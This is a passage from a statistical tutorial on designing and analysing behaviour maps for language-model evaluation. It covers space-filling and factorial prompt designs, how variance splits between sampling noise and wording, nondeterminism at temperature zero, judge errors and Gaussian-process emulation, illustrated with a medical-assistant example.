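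Maximin designs can also repeat the same few values on each coordinate. Four prompts in the four corners, for example, test only two severities. To avoid this, Morris and Mitchell (1995) searched among Latin hypercubes for the one whose closest pair is farthest apart. The hand-built design already meets this standard, since no other arrangement of eight prompts on those band midpoints has a closest pair more than 0.35 apart.

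With many coordinates, covering the whole space is unrealistic, so Lin and Tang recommend covering the combinations of a few coordinates at a time. If four coordinates are each divided into a low, middle and high third, a design based on an orthogonal array (a table that balances combinations of levels) needs only nine prompts to cover all nine combinations for any two coordinates. This suits an evaluator who suspects that only two of the four coordinates matter but doesn't know which.

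### Sobol sequences

All the designs so far require the evaluator to choose the number of prompts in advance. A Sobol sequence lists points in a fixed order, so the evaluator can stop early or continue without starting again. Each point's first coordinate is found by writing the point's number in binary, reversing the digits and placing them after a binary point. Point 6 is 110 in binary, so its first coordinate is 0.011, or 3/8.

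The second coordinate uses a fixed list of *direction numbers*, which begins 0.1, 0.11, 0.101 in binary. These correspond to the binary digits worth 1, 2 and 4. The coordinate is the sum, without carrying, of the direction numbers for the digits that equal 1. Since 6 is 4 + 2, its second coordinate is the sum of 0.101 and 0.110 without carrying, which is 0.011, or 3/8 again. Further coordinates use other lists of direction numbers.

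Points 0 to 7 are then (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 0.25), (0.125, 0.625), (0.625, 0.125), (0.375, 0.375) and (0.875, 0.875). Their largest gap is 0.37, almost the same as the Latin hypercube's. They also have a more general balance. If the square is divided into eight equal rectangles, in a pattern of 8 by 1, 4 by 2, 2 by 4 or 1 by 8, every rectangle contains exactly one point. Lin and Tang explain that the next eight points have the same property, and that all sixteen together have the corresponding property for sixteen rectangles. An evaluator who wants to keep this balance should stop when the number of points is a power of two.

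The choice between these designs may matter less than avoiding a bad one. Deng and colleagues compared several optimised Latin hypercubes on five noise-free test functions. No type was consistently best, and all had similar overall prediction accuracy. An evaluator can reasonably choose whichever design is easiest to turn into natural prompts.

### Choosing from a pool of real prompts

An evaluator with a collection of real messages can select prompts from it instead of writing one for every point. This also avoids implausible combinations. Deleting such combinations from a ready-made design is a poor substitute because it can leave too few points, spread unevenly, as Deng and colleagues warn.

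*Greedy farthest-point selection* is a simple way to spread a selection from a pool:

1. Choose any prompt to start.
2. For every remaining prompt, find the distance to the nearest one already chosen.
3. Add the prompt for which this distance is largest, and repeat.

Suppose the evaluator starts with the chest-pain prompt at (0.8, 0.5). The pool also contains a sore throat at (0.2, 0.1), a paper cut with strong reluctance at (0, 0.9), and a suspected stroke with a willing user at (0.95, 0). Their distances from the chest pain are 0.72, 0.89 and 0.52, so the evaluator picks the paper cut next because it is farthest away. The sore throat is still 0.72 from the nearest chosen prompt and the stroke 0.52, so the evaluator then picks the sore throat.

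Nogales Gómez and colleagues note that this method leaves a gap at most twice the smallest possible. This guarantee covers only the pool, so if no real message in it comes from a reluctant emergency patient, the method can't select one.

Greedy farthest-point selection favours outliers. A message in an unusual dialect, a piece of spam and a prompt with a badly wrong severity rating may all look useful because they are far from the prompts already chosen. Nogales Gómez and colleagues propose a less extreme rule, which scores each new point by how much more of the space it brings within a range of distances from the chosen points. A greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. In their tests on cubes of various dimensions, the largest gaps it left were also smaller than those left by Sobol sequences and ordinary farthest-point selection.

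Neither rule is likely to choose two wordings at the same coordinates. The left-arm message from the running example is also at (0.8, 0.5), so its distance from the chest-pain prompt is zero, and farthest-point selection would leave it until last. But evaluators need such pairs to learn how much wording matters. They could use a selection rule to choose locations, then test several differently worded prompts at some of them.

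Clustering follows the distribution of prompts in the pool more closely. To choose 40 prompts, an algorithm divides the pool into 40 groups of similar prompts, and the evaluator takes the prompt nearest the centre of each. Common methods such as k-means minimise the average squared distance between each prompt and its group's centre, so they usually create more groups where prompts are dense. This selects typical prompts and fewer isolated ones, but rare and dangerous situations may end up in a large mixed group and go untested.

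A *determinantal point process* selects at random but makes sets of similar prompts unlikely. It gives a set $S$ a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix:

$$P(S) \propto \det(K_S)$$

If two prompts have similarity $q$ to each other and 1 to themselves, the determinant of their similarity matrix is $1 - q^2$. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.19, while a pair with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.99 and is about five times as likely to be chosen. Unlike farthest-point selection, this method leaves some chance of drawing similar prompts. The evaluator can also calculate each prompt's chance of selection, which helps to correct an average for how the prompts were chosen.

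### Does spreading find more failures?

*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) evaluates *adaptive random testing*, a software-testing method close to farthest-point selection, on language models. At each step, the method draws some candidates from a pool and runs the one farthest from all previous tests. Despite its name, the basic version doesn't use the test results, so the evaluator could fix the whole order in advance.

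Yoon and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 46 prompt templates for tasks such as arithmetic, logic and classifying reviews, with up to 1,000 inputs per template. They counted an input as a failure if most of its runs gave the wrong answer. They then scored each test order from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared. A random order scores about 50.

Yoon and colleagues' best distance measure for this method was based on file compression, and treats two texts as similar if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. On average it raised the score from 49.9 to 53.5, a relative gain they report as 7.24%. The results varied greatly between tasks. On a task that involves following directions to a destination, it scored 82.6, compared with 48.3 for random order. On a small logical deduction task, it scored 35.6, compared with 49.9 for random order.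 It did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 templates.

Using distances between sentence embeddings gave no statistically significant improvement overall, and it lowered the score on an object-counting task from 50.6 to 26.1. Some of these tasks have inputs made up of brackets or lists of instructions, and embeddings may represent the differences between such inputs poorly. Spreading prompts out therefore helps only if the distance between them reflects a difference that matters to the task.

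A second version of the method measured distance only from inputs that had passed, so it could still choose inputs close to earlier failures. This improved the compression-based scores on 32 templates, but by less than 1% on average. A developer may find a cluster of similar failures useful because it reveals a pattern to fix.

The study measures how quickly a test finds failures, not how accurately a map predicts behaviour. Its modest gains are therefore weak evidence that evenly spread prompts produce better maps of language models.

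### Factors with a few fixed values

Factors such as language and persona have no intermediate values, so there is no sensible distance between English and Spanish, for example. A *full factorial design* tests every combination of these factors' values. Four factors with two values each require $2^4 = 16$ prompts. The study of preference-undermining attacks used this design, with 32 versions of every task.

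He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, used such a design for coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, had to build models of how people behave in a word game. The design combined six factors:

- two agents
- two tasks
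- two measures of success for each task
- three levels of reasoning effort
- three choices of which data to hold back for scoring
- two amounts of training data

That makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 144$ combinations, and the team ran each one once. Since the effort settings mean different things for each agent, He and colleagues compared them only within the same agent, task and measure. This gave eight comparisons, each with 18 planned runs, six at each effort level.

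Because the design is fully crossed, every run provides information about several factors at once. But each configuration was run only once, so any estimate of the sampling noise must assume that some differences between configurations are unimportant. He et al. leave replication to future work.

A *fractional factorial design* uses only a carefully chosen part of the combinations. Suppose the medical evaluator wants to test four factors with eight prompts:

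| Prompt | Language (A) | Writer (B) | Tone (C) | Length (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + |

A minus means English, the patient, a calm tone or a short message. A plus means Spanish, a relative, an anxious tone or a long message. The first three columns contain every combination of A, B and C. The evaluator multiplies them to get the fourth, counting plus as +1 and minus as −1, so $D = ABC$.

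Each value of each factor appears in four prompts. If the evaluator gives every prompt 50 runs, comparing the two languages uses all 400 runs, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.05 for rates near one half. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline would divide the same 400 runs among five prompts, with 80 runs each. Each comparison would then use only 160 runs and have a standard error of about 0.08.

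The price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call *aliasing*. Since $D = ABC$, multiplying both sides by $C$ gives $CD = AB$. The joint effects pair up as follows:

| This joint effect | Looks identical to |
|---|---|
| Language and writer (AB) | Tone and length (CD) |
| Language and tone (AC) | Writer and length (BD) |
| Language and length (AD) | Writer and tone (BC) |

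Suppose the assistant recommends a doctor 70% of the time when language and writer have the same sign, and 50% otherwise. Prompts 1, 4, 5 and 8 will have the higher rate. A joint effect of tone and length would raise the rate for the same four prompts. Running the other eight combinations would show which explanation is right, but repeating these eight prompts would not, however many times they were run.

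Each factor's own effect is also mixed with a joint effect of the other three. Evaluators usually accept this because they expect three-factor effects to be small. Two-factor effects are harder to dismiss on a system like the medical assistant, where severity and reluctance act jointly. Testing a fraction of the combinations is best for choosing which of many factors to study more closely.

Maps often combine categorical coordinates, such as language, with numerical ones, such as severity and reluctance. A *sliced* design gives each language its own space-filling set of prompts, chosen so that the sets together also fill the space. The number of prompts grows quickly with each extra category. Deng and colleagues describe the *marginally coupled* design, which needs fewer prompts. It spreads prompts well within each value of each categorical factor, but not within every combination of values.

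### Why even spacing can mislead the emulator

An emulator has to estimate both the level of behaviour at each point and how quickly behaviour changes across the space. It uses the same prompts to estimate the *length-scale*, which is roughly the distance over which it predicts behaviour will stay similar. If the assistant's advice changes abruptly between severities of 0.60 and 0.65, prompts that are all at least 0.35 apart cannot show how abrupt the change is. The random sample in the earlier table covers the space badly, but it contains two prompts only 0.10 apart, which give some evidence about changes over shorter distances.

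Zhang, Cole and Gramacy (2018), in *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates*, tested this on simulated surfaces with known length-scales. They used two to six dimensions, with 30 length-scales in each and 1,000 designs of every type per length-scale, and measured how accurately the data from each design recovered the true length-scale. In two to five dimensions, purely random points did better than maximin designs and about as well as Latin hypercubes. Maximin designs have almost no short distances between points, which pushes the estimates towards long length-scales. In six dimensions, maximin designs did better than both, because the many corners of the space lie at more varied distances from each other.

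The team then built designs with a chosen mix of distances. Designs in which all distances were equally common did worse than random sampling. The best designs had many short to medium distances and few very short or very long ones. The team also combined this pattern with a Latin hypercube.

Poorly chosen starting points had lasting effects. In one test, Zhang and colleagues began with eight points on a two-dimensional surface and let the emulator choose 56 more. Starting with random points or the new designs led to much better predictions than starting with maximin or Latin hypercube designs. A misleading initial estimate of the length-scale led the emulator to choose points that didn't help correct the estimate.

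This is good evidence against relying on maximin designs alone, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement. The surfaces had little or no noise, and the emulator's basic assumptions were correct in the main experiment. When Deng and colleagues tested the combined design, it had the lowest error with small samples on a robot-arm function but the highest errors on their four other functions. Zhang and colleagues also accept that maximin designs and Latin hypercubes work very well when the length-scale is known, which it almost never is for prompts.

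A sensible compromise is to spread most of the prompts across the space and place each of the rest close to one of them. With 40 prompts, for example, the evaluator might spread out 30 and place each of the other ten about 0.05 from one of the 30. To limit wording effects, the evaluator should change as few words as possible between the two prompts in a close pair, or write several versions of each prompt.

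### Why even spacing can miss what users send

An even spread gives emergencies as many prompts as mild complaints, even if nine in ten users have mild symptoms. Operational testing instead samples inputs in proportion to their expected use. If the assistant is already in service, the evaluator can do this by drawing messages at random from its logs.

Testing only a random sample of messages would leave rare situations almost untested. Suppose one message in 200 has severity and reluctance both above 0.8. A random sample of 400 messages would contain two of these on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. A set of 400 prompts spread evenly over both scales would include 16.

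Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, compared sampling methods that balance these aims. They tested DistilBERT, a small language model that classified reviews as positive or negative, so the results may not carry over to systems that write open-ended answers. Random samples of 200 reviews contained between 17 and 22 errors on average, depending on the dataset. A method that favoured reviews on which the model had low confidence found between 75 and 85. Because that method records each review's chance of selection, it can correct the accuracy estimate for oversampling low-confidence reviews. Another method, which divided the reviews into groups by confidence, also found 70 or more errors but generally gave the least accurate estimates of overall accuracy.

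To make a map, the evaluator can use a weighted space-filling design, in which the density of prompts follows a chosen function. Deng and colleagues describe several methods for building one. The function could, for instance, give equal weight to an even spread and to expected use. In the example above, a design of 400 prompts would include about nine emergencies with very reluctant users. It would also include more of the mild complaints that most people send than an even spread would.

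## How much of the variation is sampling noise?

Even with a well-spread set of prompts, only some of the variation in scores comes from the coordinates. The rest comes from sampling noise, which replicates can reduce, and from differences in wording, which only new wordings can average out. Knowing how large each part is helps in deciding how to divide the budget.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose the evaluator picks a point in the input space at random, then a prompt at that point, then one run of that prompt. The *law of total variance* states that the variance of any quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. If each prompt's runs form a group, then

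$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \operatorname{Var}(p) + \operatorname{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]$$

where $p$ is the prompt's behaviour rate. The last term follows from the scores being 0 or 1. Such a score equals its own square, so the average of $y^2$ is also $p$, and the variance is $p - p^2$.

The law applies again to $\operatorname{Var}(p)$, this time with all the prompts at one point as a group. Their average rate is $f(x)$ and their differences from it are the wording effects, which gives the full split:

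$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(f)}_{\text{coordinates}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(w \mid x)]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}_{\text{sampling}}$$

In the medical example, with every combination of severity and reluctance equally likely, $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ is 0.067 and the total variance of a single score is 0.250. If wording effects everywhere have the same variance as in the chest-pain and left-arm pair, 0.006, sampling noise makes up the remaining 0.177, or about 71% of the total.

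These shares depend on the prompts as well as the model. If the evaluator tested only one point, the coordinates would account for none of the variance. Benchmarks that mix very easy and very hard questions will show large differences between items for the same reason. A share measured on one set of prompts therefore doesn't apply to another.

### Noise that changes across the map

Because sampling variance is $p(1-p)$, it is largest for prompts that show the behaviour about half the time. Here are four rates from the example, treated as the rates of single prompts:

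| Prompt | Behaviour rate | Variance of one score | Runs for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, willing user | 0.98 | 0.02 | 8 |
| Trivial symptoms | 0.12 | 0.11 | 42 |
| Moderate symptoms, willing user | 0.73 | 0.20 | 79 |
| Emergency, flat refusal | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 |

The noisiest of the four also matters most, because it covers the emergencies where the assistant often fails to recommend a doctor. An emulator that assumes the same noise everywhere would give too much weight to single runs there and too little to single runs at the willing emergencies.

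A small standard error can be large relative to the failure rate. After 100 runs, a prompt with a failure rate of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.014, or 70% of the rate. For a rate of 0.50, the standard error is 0.05, or 10% of the rate. An evaluator who wants to know whether a rare failure happens once in 50 runs or once in 200 will need many more runs than the table suggests.

### Estimating the split

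The obvious estimates are biased because, with $r$ runs per prompt, sampling noise makes the observed shares $\hat p_i$ vary more than the true rates do. Suppose the evaluator runs many wordings ten times each at the point where the average rate is 0.77. The true wording variance is 0.0064, but sampling noise adds 0.0171 to the variance of the observed shares. Attributing all of the observed variance to wording would overstate the wording variance nearly fourfold.

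Wang gives a correction, which in the notation used here is

$$\operatorname{Var}(p) \approx \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i) - \frac{1}{r-1}\,\operatorname{mean}\big[\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\big]$$

With one run per prompt, $r - 1$ is zero and the formula correctly gives no answer. With a few runs of a few prompts, the result can be negative, which means the observed differences are no larger than sampling noise alone would produce.

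The correction matters even in large studies. Wang tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by comparing estimates from five answers per problem with a reference value from about 1,000 answers per problem. Without the correction, the estimated variance between problems was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. Adding problems didn't help because every problem contributed the same bias.

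Evaluators should also keep each question's score from every run, so that they can estimate the sampling variance question by question. A common shortcut is to estimate it from how much the benchmark's average score changes over a few repeats. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, the shortcut's estimate was about 500 times as variable as the question-by-question estimate.

### What measurements on language models show

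Wang's main finding is that sampling noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half that due to sampling, so sampling made up more than 80% of the variance. But this result applies to the difference in score between two models on the same questions. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation between questions. It doesn't cancel the sampling noise, because the two models' random draws are independent.

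This cancellation doesn't happen in a map of one model. Wang also found that the distribution Beta$(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is now the average accuracy, fits the accuracy of models on individual questions well. It puts most accuracies near 0 or 1, and its variance is $p(1-p)/2$. If a single model's rates followed it exactly, sampling noise would account for half the variance of a score. Half is a better rough guide for a map than 80%, but all Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and rates of refusing, flattering or recommending a doctor may follow a different distribution.

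*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a very different figure. Messing ran three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with four versions of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, the wording of the instructions for 2.7%, and repeats for very little.

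The two results are compatible because Messing's shares describe the variance of the final average. His design divides the variance between questions by 200 but the variance between repeats by the total number of runs, which is 57,600. In the medical example, sampling noise is 71% of the variance of one score, but it would be less than 1% of the variance of an average over 200 prompts with 288 runs each. So Messing's figure implies that more repeats would barely improve the average, but not that a single run reliably shows how the system behaves on a prompt.

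### What temperature zero changes

Setting the temperature to 0 still leaves some sampling noise, sometimes a considerable amount. *The Unseen Variable*, a blog post on the work of Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the lab asked a large Qwen3 model for 1,000 completions at temperature 0 and got 80 different ones. When the lab replaced the parts of the software whose rounding depends on batch size, all 1,000 were identical. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the lab as saying that services running on processors other than graphics chips have the same problem.

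Other evidence points the same way:

- *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version can change greedy outputs significantly. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are especially prone to this because a rounding difference in an early token can send the rest of the working in another direction.
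- Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, cites a study by Ouyang and colleagues of 829 programming problems, in which temperature 0 did not guarantee that ChatGPT would produce the same code twice.
- Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues that found standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature 0.

The last figure is a maximum, and answers with different text can still get the same score. For example, two answers can differ in every sentence but both recommend seeing a doctor.

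Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can get exactly repeatable outputs if they accept slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that serves language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Evaluators who use a model through a company's service have to accept whatever setup the company runs.

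The map would be no less noisy if each prompt always produced the same output. Each behaviour rate would then be exactly 0 or 1, and the sampling term would vanish. But the variance of scores around a point on the surface is always $f(1-f)$, so the wording term would grow by the same amount. At the point where $f$ is 0.77, the wording variance would rise from 0.006 to 0.177, assuming that $f$ stayed the same. The chest-pain prompt might then always produce advice to see a doctor while the left-arm prompt never did, and no number of replicates would average out that difference.

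Wang's data on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, show a milder version of this trade-off. Most of the variation came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from sampling noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. For a map, lowering the temperature therefore replaces noise that repeated runs of the same prompt can reduce with noise that only new wordings can reduce.

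### The dispute over rewording

Researchers disagree about how much variation prompt wording causes. Many studies report that trivial changes to a prompt produce large changes in benchmark scores. Messing cites one by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting choices alone changed a model's accuracy by 76 percentage points.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in eight benchmarks in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as adding typos, splitting words, padding the prompt with quotation marks, and paraphrasing. A language model and human annotators checked the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for roughly half of the variance in scores for most of the openly available models, and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

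Those shares are upper limits. The team ran each version once, so the variance they attribute to wording also includes sampling noise, as they acknowledge. If a model answered a question correctly 70% of the time however it was phrased, the method would attribute a variance of about 0.21 to rewording, even though rewording had no effect. Claude ran at temperature 0, which reduces this problem for that model but doesn't remove it.

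*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. The conventional way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options and take the most probable option as its answer. Scored this way, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, on a set of school science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the model wrote out its answers and a second language model marked them, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

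Better scoring rules can achieve the same thing without a language model as judge. On a mathematics benchmark where the scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, Hua and colleagues found similarly low sensitivity with the program and with a language model judge. Messing ran into the scoring problem by accident when one of his MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the longer replies that resulted. He excluded that prompt. If he had marked those replies as wrong, the share of variance due to prompt wording would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

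This is strong evidence that scoring can create most of an apparent wording effect, but weaker evidence that wording hardly matters, because Hua and colleagues measured stability mainly by the average over each benchmark. An average can stay the same while individual results change. If a model answers questions 1 to 80 out of 100 correctly with one version of the instructions and questions 11 to 90 with another, it scores 80% both times, but its results differ on 20 questions.

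Hua and colleagues found that rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. Only 73% of the questions had the same result every time, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. Hua and colleagues present these figures as signs of stability, which is reasonable for a benchmark average. The figures are less reassuring for a map, because more than a quarter of the questions switched between right and wrong under at least one rewording. The team used greedy decoding, so ordinary sampling can't explain the changes, though leftover variation at temperature 0 might account for some.

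The two sides also changed different things. Hua and colleagues reworded only the instructions around a question. In *Brittlebench*, ordinary paraphrases of the question did little harm to most models, while damaged text did more:

| Model | Largest loss from paraphrasing | Largest loss from typos, split words and similar damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Qwen-32b | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |
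| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |

These figures are percentage points of accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks. Except for GPT-5's, they fit the claim that a clean rewording barely changes average accuracy. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may even make questions easier by standardising the language. An evaluator who uses a language model to write all the wordings for a map could therefore underestimate how much real users' phrasing matters.

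Some of the variation that looks like wording noise could be explained by adding a coordinate. For two large models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as Romanou and colleagues added more typos. If the medical assistant responds to typos in a similar way, the evaluator could place prompts on a scale from clean to badly typed and count that variation as part of the surface instead of as noise.

These studies do not establish how large wording effects are on a behaviour map. They measure correct answers, and they vary the form of a question while keeping its content fixed, whereas two prompts at the same severity and reluctance may describe different symptoms. The evaluator of the medical assistant would have to measure the wording term directly.

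### Similar scores, different failure rates

Safety tests often use only one to three runs per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared such a test with a much deeper one. The study gave four models 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, such as fraud and weapons. The shallow test ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, while the deep test ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

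GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B looked almost equally safe in the shallow test, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deep test at temperature 0, GPT-OSS failed in 7.8% of runs and Gemma in 19.5%. Failure rates also differed widely between categories, and no model had a low rate in all of them.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences in reliability, but the extra runs in the deep test can't fully explain why its results differ. An average over three runs per prompt is noisier than one over 100, but it isn't biased towards safety. His scoring gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for failing to refuse clearly, and 0 for other failures, so the deep test's results imply average scores of about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. If the runs are independent, the shallow scores are several standard errors higher. Something else probably differed between the two tests, such as the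 scoring or the state of the service.

The extra runs do explain why he also found fewer prompts that looked perfectly safe in the deep test. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of showing no failures in three runs, but only a 13% chance in 100. For any model, the number of prompts with no observed failures will fall as runs increase, so it is meaningful only alongside the number of runs.

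Temperature had little effect on the overall failure rate of three of the models, but for GPT-OSS the rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text, so the improvement may have little to do with harmful content. The failure rates of individual prompts can also change while the overall rate stays steady, since some prompts can become riskier as others become safer.

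### Errors that replicates do not reveal

Consistent mistakes by the judge can change the shape of the map. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the answers that recommend a doctor and wrongly credits 10% of those that don't. The measured rate is then

$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)$$

If the judge's errors don't depend on the prompt, a true rate of 0.98 can be measured as 0.88, and one of 0.12 as 0.20. The map is then flatter than the assistant's real behaviour, but its peaks and valleys are still in the right places. Errors that depend on the prompt can create a false valley. For example, if the assistant tells reluctant users to "get that looked at" and the judge doesn't count this as recommending a doctor, the map will show a drop in referrals that didn't happen.

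The judge's instructions can matter as much as its accuracy. Broadwater's judge counted any answer to a harmful request as a failure unless it contained an explicit refusal. Under that rule, Gemma's failure rate was 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS. For the same outputs, the ratio was 4.2 when only harmful content counted as a failure, and 11.4 when harmful content and unclear refusals counted but incoherent text did not.

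Using a second judge can expose some of these errors. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Differences between the judges, including differences on particular responses and with particular instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance of the average safety rating. Differences between repeated verdicts from the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%. Repeated verdicts varied much more on some subjects than others, with a variance of 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes. Disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, and an error that all the judges share stays hidden, so the evaluator still needs people to check a sample.

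The system can change during a study, since companies may, as Ortin warns, update a model or the infrastructure that serves it without changing the model's name. If the medical evaluator runs all the mild cases one week and all the emergencies the next, an update over the weekend will look like an effect of severity. Running the prompts in random order spreads the change across the whole map, so it adds noise rather than a false pattern. Repeating a few prompts at the start and end of the study can reveal such a change. If the chest-pain prompt scores 85 out of 100 in the first week and 70 in the second, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, which is enough to justify a closer look.

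The usual standard error also assumes that runs are independent. Broadwater notes that shared conditions on the server may make them resemble each other, in which case the calculated uncertainty is too small. If any two runs of a prompt have a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the observed rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{r}\,\big[1 + (r-1)\rho\big]$$

With a rate of 0.85 and 100 runs, a correlation of only 0.05 between runs raises the standard error from 0.04 to 0.09. The 100 runs then give about as much precision as 17 independent ones. Spreading the runs over several days helps, because runs made minutes apart are more likely to share conditions.

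Reusing a random seed can cause a more extreme version of the problem. A seed is the number from which software generates its random draws. The repeatable mode that LMSYS describes accepts one with each request, even at temperatures above 0. An evaluator who forgets to change the seed will get the same answer 100 times and record a behaviour rate of exactly 0 or 1.

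## How does an emulator turn scattered results into a map?

After the last run, the evaluator has an observed share for every tested prompt. An emulator estimates the rest of the map by combining these shares, giving more weight to those that are less noisy and come from prompts closer to the one being estimated. Its estimates become less certain farther from the tested prompts. The standard emulator in computer experiments is the *Gaussian process*, which Sacks and colleagues proposed for simulators in 1989.

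### What the evaluator assumes beforehand

A Gaussian process starts by assuming that the rates at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, so the evaluator only has to specify a mean and a variance at each point and a covariance for each pair of points.

Take just one coordinate of the medical example, the severity $x$, with fully willing users. An evaluator with no idea what to expect might choose a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior variance of 0.09 everywhere. The standard deviation is then 0.3, so every possible rate lies within two standard deviations of the mean. The covariances come from a function called the *kernel*. A common one is the squared-exponential kernel:

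$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the prior variance and $\ell$ is the length-scale. With a length-scale of 0.2, the correlation between the rates at two severities is 0.88 if the severities are 0.1 apart, 0.61 if they are 0.2 apart, and 0.01 if they are 0.6 apart. The length-scale is thus a numerical assumption about smoothness, and the evaluator can get it wrong.

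With several coordinates, each usually has its own length-scale. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) uses this version:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left(-\sum_h \frac{(x_h-x'_h)^2}{2\ell_h^2}\right)$$

A short length-scale for severity and a long one for reluctance would mean the assistant's advice changes quickly with severity and slowly with reluctance.

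The last ingredient is the observation noise, which is the variance of an observed share around the true rate.

### One prediction by hand

Suppose that a prompt at severity 0.2 leads to a recommendation to see a doctor in 2 of 10 runs. The noise variance is about $0.2 \times 0.8 / 10 = 0.016$. With one observation $y_1$ at $x_1$, noise variance $v_1$ and prior mean $m$, the prediction at a new point $x$ has

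$$\text{mean} = m + \frac{k(x,x_1)}{\sigma^2+v_1}\,(y_1-m), \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2 - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{\sigma^2+v_1}$$

For a severity of 0.3, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The covariance between the two points is $0.09 \times \exp(-0.1^2/0.08) = 0.0794$.
2. The weight on the observation is $0.0794/(0.09+0.016) = 0.749$.
3. The predicted rate is $0.5 + 0.749 \times (0.2-0.5) = 0.275$.
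4. The variance is $0.09 - 0.0794^2/0.106 = 0.0305$, so the standard deviation is 0.175.

The same formulas give predictions at other severities, and the true rates are available because the example is an invented one:

| Severity | Predicted rate | Standard deviation | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

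Even at the tested prompt, the emulator predicts 0.25 rather than the observed 0.20, because ten noisy runs do not fully outweigh the prior mean. At a severity of 0.8, the observation has almost no influence, so the emulator returns the prior, which has a mean of 0.50. A reader who sees that mean without the standard deviation might conclude that the assistant recommends a doctor half the time, when nobody has tested anything nearby.

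These standard deviations describe uncertainty about the surface. A new test result would vary more because it also has sampling noise. If the evaluator checked the prediction at 0.3 with ten fresh runs, the observed share would typically differ from the predicted 0.275 by about 0.22, even if all the assumptions were correct.

### Several prompts at once

With more prompts, the same calculation uses matrices:

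$$\mu(x) = m + k(x)^{\top}(K+V)^{-1}(\bar y - m), \qquad s^2(x) = \sigma^2 - k(x)^{\top}(K+V)^{-1}k(x)$$

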